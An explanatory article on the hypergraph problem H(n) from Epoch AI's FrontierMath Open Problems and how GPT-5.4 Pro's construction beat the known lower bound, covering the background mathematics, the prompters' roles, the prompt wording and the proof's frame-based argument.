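# How GPT-5.4 Pro solved the Ramsey-style hypergraph problem and how the solution was confirmed

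## What did the problem ask, and where did it come from?

The Ramsey-style hypergraph problem is in combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements of objects, and concerns how many points a system of overlapping sets can have before a certain orderly pattern has to appear in it. Will Brian, a mathematician at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, contributed it to FrontierMath: Open Problems, the research organisation Epoch AI's collection of unsolved research problems for testing AI systems. In March 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, and Brian confirmed it. No AI system had solved a problem from the collection before, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch removed the problem from the collection on 31 July 2026, according to the problem's page, *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*.

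"Ramsey-style" refers to Ramsey theory, whose theorems show that any large enough structure must contain an orderly piece of a given size. The hard part is usually finding how large the structure must be, and that was true of this problem too.

### Hypergraphs, partitions and H(n)

A hypergraph is a set of points, called vertices, and a collection of subsets of them, called hyperedges or edges. An edge can contain any number of vertices, unlike in an ordinary graph, where every edge joins exactly two. A vertex that lies in no edge is called isolated.

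Brian and Larson (2021), in *Choosing between incompatible ideals*, call the orderly piece in this problem a partition. It consists of some chosen edges and all the vertices that lie in exactly one of them, and its size is the number of those vertices. The term is looser here than in everyday mathematics, since the partition need not cover the whole hypergraph.

Their first example has eight vertices and four edges. With the vertices numbered 1 to 8, the edges are {1,3,4,5}, {2,3,4,5}, {4,5,6,7} and {4,5,6,8}. There are 15 ways to choose one or more of them, and it takes a minute to go through the lot:

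- A single edge has four vertices, so it gives a partition of size 4.
- {1,3,4,5} and {2,3,4,5} overlap in 3, 4 and 5, which leaves only 1 and 2. In the same way {4,5,6,7} and {4,5,6,8} leave only 7 and 8.
- A pair with one edge from each side, say {1,3,4,5} and {4,5,6,7}, overlaps in 4 and 5 and leaves 1, 3, 6 and 7.
- Three edges always leave four vertices. Without {4,5,6,8}, for instance, the survivors are 1, 2, 6 and 7.
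- All four edges together leave 1, 2, 7 and 8.

No choice gives five. So here is a hypergraph with eight vertices, none of them isolated, whose largest partition has size 4.

Brian and Larson define H(n) as the largest number of vertices a hypergraph can have with no isolated vertex and no partition larger than n. The definition excludes isolated vertices because otherwise one could add them without limit. The example is an explicit hypergraph that anyone can check, and it proves that H(4) is at least 8.

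It isn't obvious that a largest number exists at all. Perhaps clever overlaps could keep partitions small in hypergraphs of any size. Brian and Larson rule this out with a short argument that gives H(n) ≤ n². Take a hypergraph with more than n² vertices, none isolated. If some edge holds more than n vertices, that edge alone is a partition larger than n, and the proof is over. Otherwise every edge holds at most n. Now delete edges one at a time, as long as no vertex becomes isolated. When this has to stop, each surviving edge has at least one vertex that lies in no other surviving edge, since otherwise that edge could go too. The survivors still cover more than n² vertices with at most n apiece, so there are more than n of them. Pick one private vertex from each. Those vertices, together with the surviving edges, form a partition larger than n. (For an infinite hypergraph, run the argument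 on n² + 1 of the vertices and cut every edge down to the part that falls among them.)

The deletion step also shows that a witness for H(n) never needs more than n edges. If more than n edges remained after the deletions, their private vertices would give too large a partition.

### From infinite series to hypergraphs

Counting vertices that lie in *exactly one* chosen edge looks arbitrary until one sees what the vertices used to be. They were infinite series.

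A series is conditionally convergent if it adds up to a finite number only because its positive and negative terms cancel. The usual example is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ⋯, whose positive terms alone add up to infinity. In *The subseries number*, Brendle, Brian and Hamkins (2018) studied how many sets of positions are needed so that every conditionally convergent series diverges on at least one of them. According to *Subseries Numbers for Convergent Subseries* (2025), a question that Mohammadpour posted on the website MathOverflow prompted this work. The work then led to the question of whether, given several such series, one set of positions can send all of them to infinity, each to either +∞ or −∞.

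Brian (2018) proved in *Three conditionally convergent series* that the answer is always yes for three series. For four it can be no, so the smallest collection of series that no single set of positions can send to infinity together has four members. This surprised the people who had been looking for that collection, because they had suspected that it would have to be uncountably large.

One set can't always handle every series, so Brian and Larson asked how many it can handle. They posed the question more abstractly, with ideals in place of series. An ideal is a family of sets that count as small. It includes every finite set, any part of a small set is small, and two small sets together are still small. Each conditionally convergent series has two ideals. One consists of the sets of positions on which the positive terms have a finite total, and the other consists of the sets on which the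 negative terms do. The two are incompatible, which means that some set is in one ideal while everything outside it is in the other. The set of positions of the negative terms is an example. A set of positions that belongs to exactly one of the two ideals sends the series to infinity, because only one sign has an infinite total there. Brian and Larson say that such a set "chooses between" the ideals, which gives their paper its title. They wanted a set that chooses between as many pairs as possible.

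The hypergraph comes from trying to build that set out of pieces. Each series is a vertex. The pieces are sets of positions on which no series has infinite totals for both its positive and its negative terms. Each piece gives an edge containing the series it sends to infinity. When several pieces are combined, a series in exactly one of the chosen edges still goes to infinity, because the other pieces add only a finite amount to it. A series in two chosen edges may not, because one piece may push it towards +∞ and another towards −∞. A partition of size m, in which m series each lie in exactly one chosen edge, therefore gives a way to send all m to infinity together.

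Brian and Larson deduce from this that, among any H(n) + 1 conditionally convergent series, one set of positions can send at least n + 1 to infinity. For example, H(2) = 3, so one set can do this for at least three of any four series. Because the inequality holds in only one direction, upper bounds on H(n) carry over to the series, but the lower bound that GPT-5.4 Pro improved does not by itself imply anything about them.

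### The two bounds and the gap between them

The n² bound is far too generous. Brian and Larson sharpen it to

H(n) ≤ n/1 + n/2 + n/3 + … + n/n,

by an averaging argument over all the ways of deleting edges. The sum is a little more than n ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm; more precisely it is less than n ln n + 0.578n + ½. For n = 4 it comes to 8⅓, so H(4) is at most 8, and the eight-vertex example is as large as possible.

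For the lower bound they define a sequence k_n by splitting n in half. Let a be n/2, rounded down if n is odd, and let b be the rest. Then

k_1 = 1 and k_n = a + k_a + k_b.

The recursion describes how to build a hypergraph from a witness for *a* and a separate witness for *b* by adding *a* new vertices to every edge of both. If the chosen edges come from both halves, every new vertex lies in at least two of them and is excluded, so the partition has at most *a* + *b* = *n* vertices. If the chosen edges all come from one half, that half gives at most *b* vertices and the new ones add at most *a*, so the total is again at most *n*. For *n* = 4, this construction produces the eight-vertex example, in which vertices 4 and 5 belong to every edge and each half is a copy of the three-vertex witness for *n* = 2.

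Working up from the bottom gives k_2 = 3, k_3 = 5, k_4 = 8, k_5 = 10, k_6 = 13, k_7 = 16 and k_8 = 20. Fifteen splits into 7 and 8, so

k_15 = 7 + k_7 + k_8 = 7 + 16 + 20 = 43.

The upper bound at n = 15 is 49 after rounding down. At n = 100, the recursion gives 416 and the upper bound is 518.

For large n, k_n grows like ½ n log₂ n. Since log₂ n is about 1.44 ln n, this is roughly 0.72 n ln n, while the upper bound is n ln n. The two bounds therefore differ only by a constant factor, and the exact constant, between about 0.72 and 1, remained open.

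Just before their theorem on small values, Brian and Larson write, "We conjecture that H(n) = n ln n + o(n log n)", where the last term is a remainder that becomes negligible next to n log n as n grows. They add that if this is true, the upper bound has the right coefficient. The conjecture fixes only the leading constant, at 1, and leaves the exact values of H(n) open.

Their paper gives no argument for it at that point. Brian later gave some reasons in a longer write-up of the problem for Epoch AI. He said that the upper bound is much harder to prove than the lower one, whose proof feels coarse to him, and that the lower bound turned out to be too low at n = 6 and n = 7. Two small cases are weak evidence about large n, and at n = 5, where the bounds also differ, the lower one is exact. Brian's reasons are more useful for predicting which of the two bounds would be improved first.

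### What people had tried

Brian and Larson found the first six values themselves: 1, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 14. The upper and lower bounds are equal for n up to 4. At n = 5 they allow either 10 or 11, and a page of casework rules out 11. At n = 6 the recursion gives a lower bound of only 13, but the paper presents two hypergraphs with 14 vertices that meet the conditions. Such examples were difficult to find but are easy to check by hand, because six edges have only 64 subsets.

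The seventh value came from a Java program that Lauren Ostrea, an undergraduate, wrote in 2022 for an honours project. The program searched systematically for hypergraphs with 17 and 18 vertices and no partition larger than 7. It found one with 17 vertices and, after running overnight, showed that none with 18 exists, so H(7) = 17, one more than k_7. Epoch AI lists no exact value beyond H(7).

Jacob Page, a master's student of Brian's, tried to improve the general lower bound in *Improved Bounds on a Combinatorial Problem* (2021). He noticed that k_n seems strongest when n is a power of two and weaker in between, and he built a different family of hypergraphs, arranged in rows. Write n as 2^k + m, with m between 2 and 2^k + 1. The top row has n vertices, each in only one edge. Below it are k rows of n/2 vertices each (rounded down), and each row's vertices lie in about twice as many edges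 as those in the row above. The bottom row has m vertices that belong to every edge. For n = 20, which is 16 + 4, this gives 20 + 4·10 + 4 = 64 vertices, compared with k_20 = 60 from the recursion. For n = 15, which is 8 + 7, it gives 15 + 3·7 + 7 = 43, the same as k_15.

The figures for a few values of n, most of them from Brian's write-up, show the pattern:

| n | k_n | Page's lower bound | Upper bound |
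|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 43 | 43 | 49 |
| 16 | 48 | 48 | 54 |
| 17 | 50 | 50 | 58 |
| 18 | 53 | 56 | 62 |
| 20 | 60 | 64 | 71 |
| 24 | 76 | 80 | 90 |
| 30 | 101 | 104 | 119 |

Page's bound is never worse than k_n and agrees with it near powers of two. Brian describes the improvement as roughly a term of order log n. Page's formula does somewhat better than that at its best points (it is ahead by 4 at n = 24, by 8 at n = 48 and by 16 at n = 96), but even a lead proportional to n is negligible compared with n log n, so the leading constant was still 0.72 after the thesis.

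An exhaustive computer search for a better hypergraph would take far too long, according to an estimate in Brian's write-up for Epoch AI. The estimate is for n = 15 and 45 vertices, two more than the known 43. Brian generously assumes that only hypergraphs with 15 edges of 14 or 15 vertices each need checking, because small witnesses tend to look like that. There are about 5 × 10¹¹ possible edges of those sizes and about 3.3 × 10¹⁶³ ways to pick 15 of them. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ hypergraphs a second would need on the order of 10¹³⁸ years.

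The estimate overcounts because it treats two hypergraphs as different even when they differ only in how their vertices are numbered. But 45 vertices can be numbered in about 10⁵⁶ ways, and dividing by that still leaves more than 10¹⁰⁷ candidates, far too many to search exhaustively. The estimate doesn't rule out a search that tries only some candidates, such as one that starts from a decent hypergraph and keeps adjusting it. Brian expected that progress in either direction would take some kind of conceptual breakthrough, which for the lower bound would mean a clever construction. He describes this as the consensus among the handful of people who had thought about H(n).

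### The problem as Epoch set it

Epoch released the pilot version of FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026, with 14 problems from research mathematics that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The launch post, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, gives the main selection rule, that a computer program running on an ordinary machine must be able to check a proposed solution. Epoch calls these programs verifiers. With this rule, Epoch doesn't need experts to referee every long proof that a model produces, which is slow and error-prone. The rule also skews the collection towards concrete questions, so the pilot leaned towards combinatorics and number theory.

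Brian's problem fits the rule well. A good hypergraph is hard to find, but a computer can quickly check one with 20 edges by going through all 2²⁰ (about a million) choices of edges. When a problem calls for a construction that works for every n, a program can test only some values of n, and Epoch accepts success on those as strong evidence of a general solution.

A grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the work. Epoch also sells access to the verifiers and uses the proceeds to fund new problems. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.4 Pro, is the only buyer so far, according to the benchmark's main page. OpenAI had earlier funded the original FrontierMath, a set of very hard questions with known answers, but Epoch develops Open Problems independently and is its sole owner.

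Epoch posed the hypergraph problem in three versions, whose wording survives in an archived copy of the problem's page from Epoch AI.

The warm-up required a hypergraph with at least 64 vertices, at most 20 edges, no isolated vertex and no partition larger than 20. Page's construction already provides one, so solving the warm-up would only have shown that a model understood the question.

The single challenge was the same, but with 66 vertices instead of 64. Nobody had found such a hypergraph. Brian chose 66 as a compromise, because a trivial change to the known example might have been enough to reach 65, and a number nearer the upper bound of 71 might have been impossible. The limit of 20 edges did not make the problem harder, since a witness for H(20) never needs more.

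Epoch counted the full version of the problem as the open problem. It required a Python function that takes n and returns a hypergraph with at least c·k_n vertices and no partition larger than n, for some fixed constant c greater than 1. The improvement over k_n could fail for small n but had to hold by n = 15. For n up to 100, the function had to finish within ten minutes on a typical laptop.

Before anyone had solved the problem, Brian also estimated that about ten mathematicians were highly familiar with it and that five to ten had seriously attempted it. He thought an expert would need one to three months to solve it. He expected a solution to be "moderately interesting", to appear in a standard specialty journal and to be fairly likely to lead to further mathematics. He gave a 95–99% probability that the problem was solvable as stated, well above the 80% that Epoch aimed for.

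These figures are modest compared with the rest of the pilot. "Moderately interesting" was the lowest of four grades, below "solid result", "major advance" and "breakthrough". Other problems in the set had drawn serious attempts from as many as 50 to 100 mathematicians, and their time estimates ranged from one to four weeks up to three to ten years, Epoch AI reports. Each time estimate is a guess at how long the best-placed mathematician, working full time, would need for an even chance of success. These estimates deserve little weight, since the contributors themselves stressed that such guesses might be no better than noise.

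The full problem was weaker than Brian and Larson's conjecture, although Epoch AI described the solved problem in March 2026 as a conjecture from their paper. The conjecture puts H(n) at about n ln n, which for large n is 1.39 times k_n, while the full problem required only beating k_n by some fixed factor above 1. A factor that already holds at n = 16 can be at most 1.125, because k_16 is 48 and the upper bound on H(16) is 54. At n = 15, a hypergraph with 44 vertices would have been enough to exceed k_15. An algorithm could have met every condition in the prompt and left the constant in front of n ln n well below 1.

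The other feature is that the prompt for the full problem gives k_n as the known lower bound and doesn't mention Page's bound, which was better at most values of n. At n = 20, an algorithm that returned 62 vertices would have beaten k_20 by 3 per cent but fallen short of the bound in Page's 2021 master's thesis. The single challenge didn't have this weakness, because Brian set its target at 66, above Page's 64. Page's construction could not have passed as a solution to the full problem either. It gives exactly k_n at n = 15, 16 and 17, so a solver needed something new at least at those values.

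## Who prompted GPT-5.4 Pro, what did they type, and what did it cost?

When Epoch released its open problems in January 2026, it included the prompts and invited readers to try them. The first solution came from Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who had spent the winter giving unsolved problems to chatbots. Neither specialized in hypergraphs. Barreto was a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge whose interest was number theory. Price was 23, lived in the southwest of England and had never been to university.

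### Barreto, Price and Jaff

They usually worked on the Erdős problems, a set of more than a thousand puzzles collected by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that now has a website and forum. According to a profile in Varsity, a Cambridge student newspaper, Barreto began working on them seriously in November 2025, after Aristotle, an AI system from the start-up Harmonic, produced a partial solution to one. He guessed that an undergraduate might be able to solve a few. By early December he had solved one without AI and made progress on another. He then began to try AI systems, working online with Price.

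Their first success came when GPT-5.2 solved one of the problems without human help. Barreto had Aristotle translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and announced the result on Christmas Day. Another forum user soon found that somebody had already solved the problem. Within weeks the pair had an AI proof of Erdős problem 728, which nobody had solved before, although the argument was similar to earlier work. Barreto also coauthored Feng, Trinh and colleagues' *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), a case study of Google's Gemini models on the same collection of problems.

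In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, from April 2026, Price describes getting a proof of Erdős problem 1196 from GPT-5.4 Pro without knowing anything of the problem's history. He was doing Erdős problems, as he sometimes did, by "giving them to the AI and seeing what it can come up with". He sent the answer to Barreto, who saw that it was special and told experts about it. The pair had started out by giving randomly chosen open problems to a free version of ChatGPT, until an AI researcher gave each of them a subscription to ChatGPT Pro, which includes access to OpenAI's latest models. According to Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, they check each proof by returning it to ChatGPT, asking it to look for mistakes and having it revise the argument until ChatGPT judges the result correct.

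All of this is about the Erdős problems. Barreto and Price are not known to have said publicly why they picked Brian's problem, which of them typed the messages or how many attempts they made. Epoch AI credits them jointly with having "first elicited" the solution but gives no further detail.

The number of attempts matters because people publish successes and rarely publish failures. The mathematician Terence Tao warned of this with AI and the Erdős problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. In a database of attempts compiled by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, the success rate on those problems was one to two per cent. At that rate, one success would typically take 50 to 100 attempts. Brian's problem was probably easier for the models of March 2026. Three of them later solved it in five of twelve attempts when Epoch ran them in its own software,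 so Barreto and Price could well have succeeded within a few tries, though only they can confirm that.

Epoch AI also congratulated Geby Jaff, who elicited a solution "shortly thereafter". The announcement contains nothing else about Jaff, not even which model produced the solution. If Jaff hadn't seen the first transcript, a second success so soon would be decent evidence that the first wasn't a fluke, but without the date and the conversation it is only a hint.

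Barreto said in April, after the proof of problem 1196, that he would soon join the AI for Science team at OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.4 Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Harmonic had all approached him by the time of the *Varsity* profile. The hypergraph result doesn't depend on his word, because Epoch published the conversation and anyone can test the hypergraphs, but the number of attempts is known only from him or Price.

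### The opening prompt

The transcript that Epoch AI published starts with one long message. The user first tells the model not to search the internet, then describes the task as a test of how well it can craft "non-trivial, novel and creative solutions" to a "combinatorics" problem (the quotation marks around that word are the user's). The user asks for a full solution and gives the problem in mathematical notation. The message ends with a reminder that the "unconditional argument may require non-trivial, creative and novel elements". An unconditional argument doesn't depend on another unproved conjecture.

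The mathematical content is that of the official prompt for the full problem. The user kept its conditions, down to the ten-minute limit, and reworded the definitions without changing their meaning. The presentation is different:

| | Epoch's official prompt | The prompt the user typed |
|---|---|---|
| The task | "improve this lower bound by a constant factor" | "Show that for some constant" c > 1 the bound holds |
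| What to hand in | A Python function | A full solution with an argument, and a Python function |
| Internet search | No instruction | Forbidden |
| Encouragement | None | Two calls for novelty and creativity |
| Signs of a test | A mention of the verifier | The word "test" |
| Whether the problem is open | No statement | No statement |
| Other material | An example file and rules for laying out the code | One line showing the format for edges |

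The user and Epoch both left out the fact that nobody had solved the problem, as the second-to-last row shows. Epoch's official wording comes closer to giving this away, because a request to improve a known bound sounds like research. The user's "Show that" sounds like a textbook exercise, where the statement is true and the student only has to find the proof.

This could matter a good deal to a language model. For its January launch, Epoch gave the problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think through their ordinary web apps, and the results were poor. Sometimes the models seemed set on optimisation, that is, on searching for a good example by computer, when the problem probably needed a new idea. At other times, Epoch AI found, they would "recognize the problem as open and simply give up". The prompt that the user typed works against both habits. A model that doesn't search can't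 come across the problem's own page, where Epoch had listed it as unsolved. The exercise wording removes one reason to give up, and the talk of novelty points away from number-crunching. Encouragement of this kind has a precedent, which Epoch mentions in a footnote to its launch post. One of the prompts in AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, tells the model to believe in itself. ("Who knows!" is Epoch's comment.)

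One piece of evidence suggests that the wording of the prompt made the difference. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the open problems when Epoch ran it on them. The same model later solved one for Barreto and Price.

But that comparison is weak, because the models that later solved the problem in Epoch's software did so in only a quarter to a half of their attempts. If GPT-5.4 Pro had similar odds, its failure in Epoch's test and its success in someone else's chat could easily be luck. The later successes also suggest that the problem didn't need special wording, since the official prompt is the one Epoch AI gives for its evaluations. However, those models had tools and repeated attempts, and the wording may matter more for a person typing into a chat window. Settling this would require running both prompts many times on the same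 model under the same conditions, and nobody has published such an experiment. The safest reading is that the wording may have helped but wasn't necessary.

The instruction not to search also makes the first answer easier to interpret. A model with a search tool could ignore that instruction, but the first answer contains no links or citations, while the third, written after the user told the model to read a paper, contains one. Brian and Larson's paper may still have been in the model's training data, since a version had been public since 2019. But it would have added little to the prompt for this task, because its best lower bound is k_n, which the prompt already included.

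### Message by message

In its first reply, GPT-5.4 Pro gave a complete solution to what Epoch counted as the open problem. The reply contained a rule for joining several hypergraphs into a larger one, a construction from four blocks, a proof that H(n) is at least (57/56)k_n for every n ≥ 15, and a Python function that outputs the hypergraphs. For n = 15, the function returns a hypergraph with 44 vertices, one more than k_15.

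The user's next message was "Great!" and a question about the construction's asymptotics, meaning how the new bound behaves as n grows. The model replied that the bound is about 8.33 per cent above k_n for very large n, and that the factor 57/56, an improvement of less than 2 per cent, was only what it could guarantee for every n from 15 on. The question gave the model no new information, but the answer supplied a leading constant, 13/24 in front of n log₂ n, that can be compared with other people's bounds. The model was not asked for a better construction and did not offer one.

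Then the user sent a link to Brian and Larson's paper, explained that the k_n construction came from there, noted that a still better constant was conjectured, and asked, "How far up can you push the constant?" The user didn't give the conjectured value, so the model took it from the paper. It began its reply by saying it could essentially reach that value. It let the number of blocks grow beyond four and obtained a lower bound with leading term n ln n, which matches the leading term of the known upper bound. This amounts to a proof of Brian and Larson's conjecture, which is well beyond what Epoch had asked for.

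The human contribution was largest at this point. On its own, the model had stopped at 13/24. The user had to know, or find out, that the paper contained a conjecture about the constant, and decide to ask for more. How much credit this deserves is debatable. A mathematician who had just received a new lower bound would almost certainly compare it with the conjecture, and doing so takes no special insight into hypergraphs. But the user, not the model, made the comparison, and it is impossible to tell from one conversation whether an opening prompt that asked for the best possible constant would have led to the same result directly.

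The paper may also have supplied more than a target. It contains the full proof of the upper bound, and the model could have read that argument and turned it around. Brian remarked after the solution that the model's approach "in some sense mirrors the intricacy of our upper-bound construction", according to Epoch AI. But the model had the central idea before anyone in the conversation mentioned the paper. Its first answer included a four-block pattern with the right number of vertices of each kind, and the model noted in its third answer that the general recipe produces exactly this pattern when the number of blocks is four. The model could still have used the paper to find the general formula.

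The conversation also covered particular values of n, and the model produced a Python function that returns a hypergraph for each n from 15 to 25. Brian's write-up for Epoch AI lists the best earlier bounds for each n from 15 to 30, so the results can be compared directly with those. This part did involve a computer search, through ways of combining smaller pieces, and the model described the results as the best it had found, not as the largest possible. It had exhaustively checked the finished hypergraphs only for n = 15, 17 and 21, and for the others it relied on the rule for combining pieces. It then suggested merging these results with its general construction so that one function would cover every n.

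The user thanked the model and asked for a self-contained report that would isolate the hypergraph problem, prove the asymptotics of the lower bound and include a section on generating witnesses in practice, with enough detail to withstand an ordinary journal's review. The user added that the report didn't need to repeat most of "Brain-Larson" (the user's spelling). The request contained no mathematics beyond the names of things the model had already done. GPT-5.4 Pro returned a PDF, its source in LaTeX (the typesetting system that mathematicians use) and code for producing the hypergraphs.

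Epoch links to that report from the problem's page. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, a later project to translate the proof into Lean, lists GPT-5.4 Pro as the report's author and Barreto and Price as its "prompters".

### What the people contributed

Barreto and Price chose the problem. One or both of them reworded the official prompt, kept the model off the internet for the first answer, supplied one paper and pressed for a better constant. They also asked for a report, which shaped how the model presented the result. Epoch AI considered these contributions enough to offer both of them coauthorship with Brian on any paper that follows.

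The opening prompt, the question about asymptotics, the message with the paper and the request for a report contain no constructions, lemmas or corrections, and no mention of Page's thesis and its better lower bounds. The user also didn't ask the model to check its first answer for errors before moving on, which is a little surprising given the routine Castelvecchi describes. Perhaps the pair checked it in a separate chat, or simply ran the code.

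The human input also includes what Brian and Epoch put into the problem statement. The recursion for k_n shows that joining two smaller hypergraphs can produce a good one, and the model's first answer extends that idea to four. The condition at n = 15 gives a size by which an improvement should exist. Any solver who used the official prompt had this information too. The typed prompt added only a firmer suggestion that the statement was true, which Brian already thought very likely.

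The transcript shows that the user did not steer GPT-5.4 Pro step by step to the solution to Epoch's problem, because there was only one turn. The sharp bound came two messages later, and neither message contained a hint about how to build anything. Brian, the mathematician who set the problem, does not appear in the conversation, and Epoch's account has him confirming the solution afterwards. One reader who commented under Epoch AI's announcement argued instead that Brian and two other people had between them hit on the right sequence of prompts and responses, and that "we are deep into Clever Hans territory". Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small movements of the people who questioned it. The comparison would be stronger if the user had guided the model over many turns, approving good steps and discouraging bad ones.

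The transcript doesn't rule out the possibility that it was selected from many attempts. A laptop can check a proposed hypergraph for n = 15 in moments, so someone with no expertise could have sent the same prompt repeatedly, discarded every answer whose hypergraph failed, and published the conversation that worked. Selecting an answer this way adds no mathematical ideas, so it wouldn't change who deserves credit for the construction, but it would make the model look less reliable. The missing number of attempts is therefore the most important gap in the account of the human's role.

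Speaking to Varsity about his work on the Erdős problems, Barreto said that "anyone interested in these problems could have done this". That seems about right for the first answer to Brian's problem, since anybody with access to the model could have typed the prompt, though it took some thought. The follow-up about the constant needed someone who had looked at the paper, or at least knew of its conjecture.

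### Time and money

Epoch has not published the session's running time, token count or price, and these don't seem to be public anywhere else. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which developers measure and sell a model's output.) The length of the visible answers is a poor guide to these figures, because the transcript contains only the finished messages, and most of the computation in models of this kind goes into reasoning before they answer.

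The nearest comparison is Erdős problem 1196, which GPT-5.4 Pro solved for Price about a month later. The Decoder reports that the model took about 80 minutes to find that solution and another 30 to write it up as a LaTeX paper. That problem was in number theory, though, and solving times can vary a lot between problems. The hypergraph conversation also involved more separate tasks, including the search over small n. It could plausibly have taken an hour or several hours, but this estimate extrapolates from a single case.

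According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch's own tests in July 2026 allowed a model four attempts at each problem, with up to one million tokens of output per attempt and a web search tool. These limits applied to a different set-up, so they don't show how many tokens GPT-5.4 Pro used in its chat with the pair.

Barreto and Price may have paid nothing for the session, since they probably used the ChatGPT Pro subscriptions that the AI researcher had given them. A subscription's flat fee covers easy and hard requests alike, so it doesn't show how much computing the answer took or what it cost OpenAI.

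## How does the first answer beat the old bound?

GPT-5.4 Pro's first answer, in the transcript from Epoch AI, begins by restating the problem as a requirement that, for every selection of edges, at most n vertices lie in exactly one selected edge. With 15 edges there are 32,767 selections, and the aim is to include as many vertices as possible while meeting this limit for every selection.

The rest of the answer guarantees this without checking each selection. Like Brian and Larson's recursion, it builds large hypergraphs out of small ones, but it can join four at a time, while theirs joins two.

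### Frames and the substitution lemma

A join combines hypergraphs called *blocks*. Each block has a capacity, which is an upper bound on the size of its partitions. The join keeps all the blocks' vertices and edges and adds some shared vertices. For instance, a vertex shared by blocks 1 and 3 lies in every edge of those two blocks and in no other edge. The joined hypergraph should have no partition larger than the sum of the blocks' capacities.

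That depends on which shared vertices one adds. In the model's solution, a safe pattern of shared vertices is called a frame. The test for a frame replaces each block with a single edge that has as many private vertices as the block's capacity. For each group of blocks, it then discards every shared vertex that involves a block outside the group. The pattern is a frame if, for every group and every selection of the group's edges, the number of vertices in exactly one selected edge is at most the group's total capacity.

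There is an easier way to check this. The private vertices of the selected edges already use up the capacity of the selected blocks, so any shared vertices that the selection covers exactly once must fit into the capacity of the idle blocks, which are the blocks in the group with no selected edge.

By the substitution lemma, a frame stays safe when the real blocks are put back in with all their edges. To prove this, we select any edges of the joined hypergraph and sort the blocks by how many of those edges they contain.

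- **Two or more selected edges.** The block's own vertices contribute at most its capacity, because the block has no larger partition. Every shared vertex that involves this block lies in at least two selected edges, so it doesn't count at all.
- **One selected edge or none.** These blocks form a group. A block with one selected edge contributes the vertices of that edge, and there are at most as many as its capacity, because a single edge is already a partition. The only shared vertices still in play are those that involve no block outside the group. Each of them counts if exactly one of its blocks has a selected edge. This is the situation in the frame test, so the group contributes at most its total capacity.

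The two contributions add up to at most the sum of all the capacities, which proves the lemma. A frame has to pass the test for every group because a block with several selected edges may use its whole capacity on its own vertices, leaving none for shared ones.

The model's version of this proof is one short paragraph. It doesn't state that a single edge can't hold more vertices than its block's capacity, but this follows directly from the definition. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* contains a computer-checked proof of the lemma.

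With two blocks, the lemma gives back the old bound. For blocks of capacities a and b, with a no larger than b, the old construction adds a vertices to every edge of both. These form a frame, since the idle block has room for them whenever only one block is in use, and so

H(a + b) ≥ a + H(a) + H(b).

Splitting n as evenly as possible turns this into the recursion for k_n. Two blocks cannot take more shared vertices than that, because a selection from the larger block leaves only *a* units of idle capacity. Doing better with frames requires joining more than two blocks at once.

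### Thirteen shared vertices instead of twelve

The model's main pattern joins four blocks of capacity 3. It has 13 shared vertices: one for each of the six pairs of blocks, one for each of the four triples, and three that all four blocks share. The total capacity is 12. All the pairs are treated alike, and so are all the triples, so only the number of selected blocks matters:

| Blocks with a selected edge | Private vertices | Pairs covered once | Triples covered once | Full sets covered once | Total |
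|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

In the second row, suppose the selection uses blocks 1 and 2. The pairs that contain exactly one of 1 and 2 are {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}, and the triples are {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}. The three vertices shared by all four blocks lie in both selected edges, so they no longer count.

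Every total is exactly 12. The smaller groups, which matter when some block has two or more selected edges, sometimes total less than their capacity. Groups of three blocks have a capacity of 9 and totals of 6, 8 and 9. Groups of two have a capacity of 6 and totals of 4 and 6. A single block has a capacity of 3 and a total of 3. The pattern is therefore a frame.

The old method can join the same four blocks in two stages. It first joins 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, adding three shared vertices each time, and then joins the two results with six more. That makes 12 shared vertices, one fewer than in the model's pattern. A selection with one edge from block 1 and one from block 2 leaves half the capacity unused, because it covers the six private vertices once but every shared vertex either twice or not at all. The same happens with blocks 3 and 4. The other 13 ways to select blocks all reach the full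 12.

Those two slack selections account exactly for the missing vertex. Suppose that a pattern on four blocks of capacity 3 has p pairs, t triples and f full sets, counting repeats. A selection of one block leaves room for 9 shared vertices, a selection of two leaves room for 6, and a selection of three leaves room for 3. Averaging the shared vertices covered once over all selections of each size gives

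- one block: (2p + 3t + 4f)/4 ≤ 9
- two blocks: (4p + 3t)/6 ≤ 6
- three blocks: p/2 ≤ 3

Adding the first inequality, half of the second and a third of the third gives p + t + f ≤ 9 + 3 + 1 = 13. No pattern on these blocks can therefore have more than 13 shared vertices, and a pattern reaches 13 only if every selection is filled to capacity. In the two-stage join, two of the six two-block selections each fall short by 6, so the average shortfall across the six is 2. Half of that is 1, which is why the join has 12 shared vertices instead of 13.

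Brian says on Epoch AI's problem page that the solution "eliminates an inefficiency in our lower-bound construction". That fits this explanation well, although he doesn't say which inefficiency he means.

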